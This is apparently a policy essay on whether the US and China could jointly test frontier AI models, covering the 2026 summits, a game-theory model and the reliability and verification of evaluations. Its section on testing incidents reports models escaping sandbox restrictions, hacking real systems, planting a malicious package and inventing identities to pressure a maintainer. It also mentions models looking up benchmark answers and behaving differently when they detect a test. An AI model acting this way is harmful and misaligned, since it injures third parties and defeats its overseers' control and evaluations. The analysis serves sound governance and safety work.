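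The essay's timetable is less encouraging, because tests for cyberattack or weapons abilities would come much later. The essay argues that a comprehensive agreement is unlikely soon, so it recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Yet it also says that a single technical standard can take years to negotiate while AI changes much faster, and it expresses doubt that traditional evaluation methods can predict what advanced agents will be able to do.

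Chinese scholars go beyond the official line. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, criticise proposals that model AI governance on nuclear controls. They argue that the comparison ignores differences between the two technologies, and that Cold War thinking reduces the problem to two powers. Su and Jia still want global cooperation on AI safety, but in a form that fits AI and today's balance of power.

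### Why China might refuse outside testers

A thorough test of an unreleased model requires either its weights or deep access to a version without safeguards. Weights can leak, and a list of a model's weaknesses would help anyone trying to attack or copy it. These risks are a weak reason to refuse foreign tests of open-weight models, but they would become a serious one if China began to keep its best models closed.

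Beijing also has reasons to distrust the likely testers. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips, and the NSA leads the new American testing scheme. Chinese officials would have to assume that both the department and the NSA could see the results. One American proposal, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, would openly use test results to decide which Chinese models to keep out. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and another American model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted a comprehensive system for preventing such risks set up quickly.

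Another reason is the fear that safety rules are a way to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, accepts that loss of control is a real risk but blames the United States for paying too little attention to safety. It also opposes countries that put their own security above that of others, a phrase that the November essay repeats.

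Whether a testing rule would hold China back depends on how governments write it. If they set a limit on model capabilities, American developers would usually reach it and have to stop first, so Chinese developers could catch up. If testers could delay a Chinese release for vaguer reasons, such as the developer's ties to the state, there would be good reason to fear that the rule would hold China back.

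### Why it might agree

China faces the same dangers from AI as other countries. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities around the world, and that investigators traced the attacks to more than one country. Chinese models can also behave in ways their developers did not intend. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of an AISI test environment. Moonshot could learn from this finding even though it came from a foreign government.

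Trade gives Chinese companies another reason to accept testing. They already have to test their largest models to sell them in the EU, and a result that foreign buyers trusted would help companies such as Moonshot argue against a ban in the United States.

China also wants a leading role in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues thought this ambition explained the government's support for CnAISDA more than worry about catastrophe did. A government with that motive is more likely to join a testing scheme it helped design than one the United States and its allies have already built. It might also join to gain status and then do little of the testing.

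China could gain more than its officials' statements suggest from an agreement that let China and the United States test each other's models. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models, while the strongest American models are closed and officially unavailable in China. The agreement would therefore give Chinese testers more new access than American testers, which might make Washington reluctant to offer it.

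The answer depends on what kind of foreign test China would have to accept.

| Arrangement | What China would have to share | Prospects at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign institutes test published weights | Nothing new | Already happening without China's consent |
| Chinese and foreign institutes run the same tests and compare scores | Methods and scores | Fits official statements, but nobody has agreed to it |
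| China accepts foreign results in its own filing system | Control over part of its approval process | Unlikely for content; possible later for severe risks |
| Foreign staff test unreleased Chinese models | Early access to secret models | No sign that China would agree |

China allows international inspectors into some of its civilian nuclear facilities, so it does not reject foreign inspection in every field. But inspectors can account for nuclear material without learning how to build a better reactor, and it is harder to test an unreleased AI model without exposing commercial secrets.

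Running the same tests on a published Chinese model would avoid that problem. Shanghai AI Laboratory and AISI could each download the weights, run the tests and compare results, as three members of the International Network did with Llama in 2024. Cyber tasks would be better than biological ones, because the institutes could use flaws that software makers have already fixed and would not have to share information about weapons.

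## Why have the United States and China not agreed on common tests?

American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on a published model without revealing secrets, but their governments have not agreed to do so. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The only sign of cooperation on testing so far is a sentence in a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expects the two countries to exchange best practices.

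### What the leaders agreed in 2026

The two governments held one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent said during the visit that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. But the White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, and contains nothing on AI. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders had discussed an official AI dialogue but had not formalised it.

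On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for a state visit. When it ended, the White House and China's State Council published nearly identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a channel for AI incidents.

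These are the firmest AI commitments of the year, because both governments put them in writing in almost the same words, but neither concerns testing. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The governments also published different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

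Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was one official's expectation, not a joint commitment. The governments could also fulfil it by swapping documents they have already published, without running a test, sharing a score or accepting a limit.

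Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not one specific to AI. The account does not mention testing.

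The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions them, so this claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

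### Why they have not gone further

Each government suspects that AI safety rules would help the other. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. Trump called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state media said Amodei's warnings were fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage.

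Trump's main argument is that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States and that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In April Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, as the Miami Herald reported. If thorough tests delayed American models by three months while Chinese developers released theirs untested, the United States would lose at least half of that lead.

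This argument is much weaker against short tests. A 30-day review would use up a sixth to a third of the lead only if the developer stopped all other work while it waited, and in practice its researchers would already be building the next model.

China, by contrast, worries that safety rules would keep it in second place, and American chip policy gives it some reason to. In July, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI even as it sought talks, according to Asia Times. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them with its rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks, because he considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But common tests would require Beijing to discuss its models' weaknesses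 with a government that is openly trying to keep them inferior.

Accusations of theft have also made access to models harder to negotiate. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. One of the agencies, the NSA, also leads the new American testing scheme. Testing a model resembles distilling it, because both involve sending it large numbers of difficult prompts and collecting the answers. An American developer would therefore want strict limits on what a Chinese tester could ask and keep, which would make the test less thorough.

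Both governments also keep secret much of what the other would need to know, such as the American cyber benchmark and the scores from China's own tests. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argue AI talks are worthwhile because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to hold talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose little.

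Finally, the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI on principle. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

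Taken literally, Kratsios's objection does not rule out common tests, because two countries can compare results without creating a global regulator. A test that could stop an American company from releasing a model would be much harder to reconcile with his objection. China prefers to work through the United Nations, so the two governments would probably also disagree about who should run such a test.

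### Testing as a two-player game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much trust an agreement would need. Suppose the United States and China can each either test their frontier models thoroughly and hold back any that prove dangerous, or race, which means releasing them untested. Each must choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

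The payoffs in this example are invented, and higher numbers are better. If both countries test, each gets 4 because both avoid disasters and neither falls behind. If neither tests, each gets 2. A country that tests alone gets 0 because it falls behind and is still exposed to the other's untested models. A country that doesn't test while the other does gets 3 because it moves ahead, but its own untested models may cause a disaster at home.

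| | China tests | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States does better by testing if it is sure that China will test (4 rather than 3), and by racing if it is sure that China will race (2 rather than 0). The same is true for China. Both countries prefer that both test, but they can get stuck racing because neither gains by being the only one to test. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

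In reality neither country is sure. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will test. Then the United States can expect the following:

- from testing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Testing is better for the United States when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is above two thirds. If the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China will test, testing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. At 70%, testing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it tests.

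If each country can check whether the other is really testing, a country that finds itself testing alone can stop early. It then loses less ground, and its payoff rises from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from testing becomes 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is more than the *p* + 2 expected from not testing whenever *p* is above one half. The checks therefore lower the amount of trust required for an agreement, even though they don't make either country more trustworthy.

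The result changes if a country that gets ahead expects to stay ahead for good, so that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Testing, worth 4*p*, would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the United States were certain that China would test, it would race and get 5 rather than 4. China would reason the same way, and both would end up with 2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The checks described above raise the value of testing to 3*p* + 1, but that is still one point less than racing at every level of trust.

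Countries can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly, and the United States and China would play again with every new generation of models. If each promised to test for as long as the other did, a country that broke the promise would gain one point once (5 instead of 4) and then lose two points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Keeping the promise would usually be worthwhile. But this works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated and expects later rounds to matter, which a government won't if it thinks the next generation of AI will settle the contest.

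### Which version fits?

People in the debate don't give numbers, but their arguments imply different payoffs. Trump's claim that the leader "wins" fits the version in which the payoff for racing alone is 5. If he is right, promises to test are worth little. In May, Bessent also called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance", although he thought this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

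The view of Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, is closer to the assurance game. She thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could make cooperation politically easier by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also sees a growing need for cooperation. According to George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, China believes the main problem is that Americans think one country can gain only what the other loses.

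Amodei's position combines parts of both. He believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, which makes testing alone look very risky, but also that slowing AI development worldwide will require cooperation with China. He proposes keeping the restrictions on chips. In the game, a longer lead raises the American payoff from testing alone, because the United States can delay and still stay ahead. But the same restrictions make China less willing to cooperate, so they may reduce the probability that China tests by more than they reduce the probability needed to make testing worthwhile for the United States.

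The assurance game seems to fit loss of control and bioterrorism better than cyberattack. If a model escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the country that raced may be the first to suffer. In July, for example, a group of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. A country can gain little by racing alone when the likely victims are at home. Cyberattack is different because both governments want strong hacking tools and may see an untested lead as an advantage, but it is also the danger for which the two countries could most easily share test tasks.

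The two governments may also value the outcomes differently. Suppose that racing alone is worth 3 to China but 5 to the United States. The United States will then race whatever China does. If Chinese officials realise this, they will race too, even though they would prefer that both countries test. An agreement will last only if both governments believe that a lead of a few months is worth less than protection from the other's dangerous models.

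Testing that barely delays a country avoids this problem, because a country that skips it gains almost no lead over one that does it. In the game, a country that raced while the other tested would then get less than the 4 it gets when both test, and a country that tested while the other raced would get more than the 2 it gets when both race. Each country would do better by testing whatever the other did, so they would not need an agreement. This is probably why institutes in both countries already test for severe dangers. They learn about weaknesses that defenders can repair, and developers lose little time. Trust becomes necessary when a test can reduce a country's lead, as it could if a bad result automatically blocked a model's release. Neither country has such a rule for these tests.

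Neither government currently has much reason to believe that the other will test models thoroughly. Chinese officials see a voluntary and mostly secret American scheme, and American officials see a Chinese approval system that mainly checks political content. Each could reasonably think the chance of the other testing thoroughly is well below two thirds, even if both would prefer that everyone did.

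### Do small channels lead to common tests?

Supporters of the incident channel don't expect it to change these beliefs quickly. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that it requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Sun would start with named contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also stress the need for regular contact before an emergency, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the summit's emphasis on regular work between officials as an effort to make stable relations last longer (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

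Such a channel could plausibly lead to common tests. To classify incidents, officials would have to agree on what makes one serious, and that is close to agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. Suppose an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's network in the other. Both governments would want to know whether a person had ordered the attack or the model had acted by itself. To find out, their experts might rerun the model together in a simulated network, which would amount to a joint capability evaluation.

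The opposing worry is that the channel will replace common tests. Unlike an alert, which goes out after something has gone wrong, a test can reveal the danger before release. But leaders can present either as progress on AI safety, and the channel is much easier to set up. Once they have announced it, they may feel little pressure to do anything harder. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel a useful and easily achievable confidence-building measure, but expects it to do little to reduce competition.

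The channel may not even work well as an alarm. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani also points out that the plan leaves out private companies. Unless companies report incidents, a government may not know that it has anything to warn its rival about. They are usually the first to learn of an AI incident, though sometimes they learn late, as OpenAI did with the attack on Hugging Face.

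The record so far better supports those who doubt that small steps lead to larger ones. In May Bessent promised a protocol on best practices, but in November he still expected only to exchange such practices. The pledge on military AI followed a narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump and Xi reportedly extended this idea to all major military action, again without saying how either country would verify compliance.

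However, there is little evidence that the channel replaced anything better. Trump opposed new guardrails before the two governments agreed to set it up, and nobody has described a plan for common tests that the governments dropped in its favour. Without the channel, they would probably have reached no agreement on AI in September. It is therefore worth having, but it leaves most of the obstacles to common tests in place. It does not loosen the chip controls, settle the dispute over distillation or show either country what the other's developers are testing.

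The dialogue has a better chance of doing that last job, if it survives. It depends on a broader truce that could easily break down. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and analysts told CNA that the new chip rule and changing politics in Washington would strain relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the institutes for a joint test of a published model there, without needing a treaty.

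## Are capability tests reliable enough to bind states?

If American and Chinese institutes tested the same published model and got different scores, experts could learn from the difference, but a treaty that restricts every model above a certain score would leave much less room for disagreement. If American testers put a Chinese model above the limit and Chinese testers put it below, the United States would demand that China hold the model back, and China would refuse. Current tests are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous but much worse at showing that it can't, so two honest teams can easily reach opposite verdicts.

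### What a legal limit demands of a test

Researchers mostly use tests to compare models. If a test understates every model by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. A legal limit turns a score into a yes or a no, so a small error near the limit can change the verdict. For the limit to work, honest testers must reach the same verdict, and a model that crosses it must be dangerous in the real world as well as in the laboratory.

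Suppose a treaty restricts every model with at least a 50% chance of completing a simulated attack, but does not say how many attempts the model gets. One model succeeds on 5% of attempts. Its chance of failing all of *n* independent attempts is 0.95ⁿ, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
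| 50 | 92% |

A team that allows one attempt clears the model easily, but the verdict changes at the fourteenth attempt, so a team that allows 50 restricts it.

Test results would still depend on chance even if the treaty fixed the number of attempts. If the rule restricts any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts, about 40% of teams will see this model succeed and 60% will not. Two teams that follow the rule will therefore disagree about 48% of the time.

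The right number of attempts also depends on the danger being tested. A hacker who can keep trying without setting off alarms needs only one success in 50, while someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may have materials for only a few attempts. Under the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should combine results from multiple attempts in a way that suits what they want to measure and report how they did it, but the choice of method is theirs.

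Many published results come from too few attempts to settle a close case. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%, so the result can't show whether the model is above or below a 50% limit. Larger tests have smaller margins of error, but those margins still matter. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 is not clearly better.

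### Effort, tools and computing budget

Elicitation can change a score by more than chance does, and the resulting error usually understates what a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave frontier models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on a medical test and a software test.

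All ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking tasks had scores that were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. Using the same token limit for every danger would therefore be wasteful for some tests and too low for others.

Whether a treaty restricts a model could depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use during testing. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate for frontier models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a treaty restricted models that could complete eight-hour hacking tasks, the same model would be far below the limit in a laboratory that used the smaller budget and far above it in one that used the larger. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed budget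 would increasingly understate their capabilities.

Test scores also depend on the software around a model. In 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra its ARC-AGI-3 test with two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's own setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which also cost less to run ($19,000 instead of $26,000).

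ARC Prize will now publish scores with and without the developer's software side by side, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A treaty would have to specify which score counts. The higher score, achieved with the software, is the better guide to what the model can do, but testers need the developer to supply that software. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, but a developer that expected a high score to bring restrictions would have little reason to hand over its best tools.

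Testers can draw different conclusions from the same results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting a curve to the same data would lower this estimate by up to 35% for recent models. The same methods would raise the estimate for an 80% chance of success by up to 100%.

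### Leaked questions and outgrown tests

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed problems rejected correct answers. Leaked answers raised scores and faulty problems lowered them, but the two errors did not necessarily cancel out.

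Hacking tests can leak in the same way. CAISI checked the records of its tests on Cybench, the set of hacking problems, and found that GPT-5 had looked up published solutions online in three cases and an older OpenAI model in one.

Tests also become too easy within months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the institute's set of short hacking problems had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. On ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into attacks, the best American models averaged 76% in July. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, according to Willison.

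METR has had a similar problem with software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limits of the model's ability. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

A test that has become too easy can still support a simple limit, because a model that scores 100% is clearly above it. But when every leading model is above the limit, the test can't show which ones are the most dangerous, and governments have to restrict them all or find a harder test.

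### Changes after the test

A test result describes the version of a model that was tested. Some weeks after its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference alone could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and AISI had found that the earlier version could not complete it. A treaty would therefore have to define when an updated model counts as a new one.

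Better software can add abilities without any change to the model, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Falling token prices also let more people afford an attack that needs 100 million tokens. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

### Tests that are too dangerous to share

Two states can adopt a common test only if both know what is in it, and the most relevant tests are the hardest to share. A thorough test of biological weapons skills may need to include questions and correct answers about how to make the weapons. ISED advises evaluators to withhold this material and instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions, using harmless invented examples if necessary.

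The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests. Developers would publish the research question, the general method and the main findings. They would share detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat only with trusted government agencies, researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses and private question sets would go only to those who need them to deal with the risk. The brief notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Rival governments are most likely to doubt such claims.

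These levels work best among allies. ISED suggests the members of the International Network as trustworthy recipients of sensitive results, but China isn't a member. The United States is also unlikely to show Chinese officials its classified cyber benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the government may not even tell American developers how their own models scored. Anyone who knew the questions could also train a model to fail them on purpose.

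Each government could instead write its own secret questions to the same public specification. Both would then run their questions on the same open-weight models and compare the average scores to see whether the two sets were equally hard. If the models scored 40% on the American questions and 60% on the Chinese ones, a 50% limit would be stricter in China, and the testers could adjust it. But two sets that are equally hard for today's open models may not be equally hard for a much stronger one. Neither government could check whether the other's questions were relevant to the real danger, either.

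### When models under test attack real systems

In 2026, testing caused serious security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). That review and a later search found four cases in which Anthropic's models had entered real systems.

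Anthropic traced all four to hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of the exercise's fictional target.

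UK AISI discovered a similar incident on 28 July, though it had deliberately connected the models to the internet to test what they could do under a real attacker's conditions. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the person who approved changes. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

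In both organisations' tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is common in such tests. A treaty that sent models to testers abroad would increase the number of places where models run without these safeguards. AISI is an experienced tester, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, but the models' behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not find its earliest case, from January, until August. A less experienced institute might never notice such an attack.

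The diplomatic risk may be greater than the technical one. If an American model under test in Shanghai broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital would see an attack from a Chinese state-backed laboratory, and Washington would have to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident. Before any such test, the two governments would need to agree on how to isolate the site, who would monitor the test and who would pay for damage. Either government could use the new incident channel, if it works, to warn the other.

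Developers will probably be more cautious about sending models abroad. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A treaty could give foreign testers a legal right of access, but a developer could still argue, perhaps with good reason, that a particular site was unsafe.

Tighter security at a test site may also change a model's scores. AISI had allowed models internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. It now requires staff to justify that access and is building finer controls to keep its tests realistic. Laboratories with different network rules would measure different abilities, so a treaty would have to standardise those rules too.

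The incidents also revealed a gap in developers' tests. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. A model can therefore pass every test its developer has thought of and still do something dangerous.

### Imperfect measurements behind other rules

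Defenders of binding tests can reply that governments already enforce rules with imperfect instruments. British police take two breath samples from a suspected drink-driver and must use the lower reading, which gives the driver the benefit of the doubt while keeping the limit binding.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a much larger error when they signed a treaty in 1974 that banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. Neither side could predict the exact size of its own explosions either, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

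This did not prevent disputes. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on ways to measure explosions at each other's test sites.

The precedent shows that states can accept a limit they can't measure precisely. But seismologists knew roughly how large their error was, and their estimates could be too high or too low, whereas AI testers often don't know how much ability they have missed. A model's ability also depends on the tools and computing budget it gets, while an explosion has one true size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that countries might be unable to verify many important properties of each other's models even if they solved the security problems,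 because the science of evaluation was at an early stage. Testers now understand the effect of computing budgets much better, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that the paper's conclusion still holds for a model's behaviour.

### What would make AI tests good enough

A treaty could start by requiring testers to report a confidence interval for each model's success rate. If the whole interval lay above the limit, the developer would have to restrict the model. If it lay entirely below, the model would pass for now. If the interval included the limit, testers would run more attempts. Under a 50% limit, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would require more testing, but 30 successes in 100 would give an interval of about 22% to 40%, and the model would pass for now. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the larger test would use up to 10 billion tokens, so testers would run it only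 in close cases.

Governments would also have to agree on elicitation. Testers could report scores at several token budgets and keep raising the budget until the scores stopped improving. AISI is working on a way to identify the smallest budget that gives an informative result. For hacking tests, the treaty could set the limit in money instead of tokens, based on what a serious criminal group could afford. The number of tokens would then rise as prices fell. Developers would have to supply their best software, and testers would also try their own.

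Models would have to be tested more than once a year. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. A technical body would need the power to order a new test after a major update and to replace a test that has become too easy, without asking governments to renegotiate the treaty.

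Independent replication would catch many of the remaining mistakes. Two institutes would test the same version of a model without seeing each other's scores, then exchange records, as members of the International Network did in their joint exercises. If they still disagreed, a third institute would repeat the test.

Together these steps would make verdicts more consistent, but they would not prove that a high score means real danger. Proving that would require more realistic tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a harmful task, or simulated networks with active defenders, which AISI plans to add.

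Some uses also require more reliable tests than others. Existing tests are probably reliable enough to trigger a warning to other governments, further testing or stronger safeguards, because a false alarm would then do fairly little harm. An automatic ban would need stronger evidence. When a model completes an attack, the result is hard to dispute because other testers can study the record and repeat the test, but a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. States could therefore commit to acting on evidence that a model is dangerous long before they could safely accept a low score as proof that it isn't.

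## Can a state check a rival's test results without seeing the model?

Suppose the United States and China agree not to release any model that can complete a certain simulated cyberattack, and China reports that its newest closed model failed to complete it. American officials doubt the report. China won't hand over the model's weights, and the United States won't hand over its secret test tasks.

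To verify China's test results, another state would have to establish that the tested model is the one China really uses, that the testers ran the test properly, and that China isn't hiding a stronger model. Cryptography and secure hardware can in principle show which model the testers used and what they did with it, without revealing the weights or the tasks. Finding a hidden model would instead involve counting chips, watching data centres and talking to the people who work there. China's own word would not be enough for any of this. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers' reports on their own models do not replace outside checks.

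### Fixing which model is under test

The developer first calculates a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A standard hash of Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights has only 64 characters.

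China gives the United States the model's hash before the test. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can't substitute another model later without producing a different hash. The American testers can commit to their tasks in the same way, which prevents them from swapping in harder tasks after seeing the results without revealing the tasks to the Chinese developer in advance.

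A hash identifies a file but gives no information about its quality. A developer could commit to a deliberately weakened model, and inspectors would discover this only by comparing it with the model in use. A hash also changes with any update, even a harmless one, so Scher and Thiergart suggest audit trails, which are tamper-resistant logs of every change to a model. An inspector could use one to confirm that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one, although even a small update can add a dangerous ability.

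### Running the test in a sealed environment

The test then has to run somewhere that protects both the weights and the tasks. One option is a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Nvidia sells a version for AI chips called Confidential Computing.

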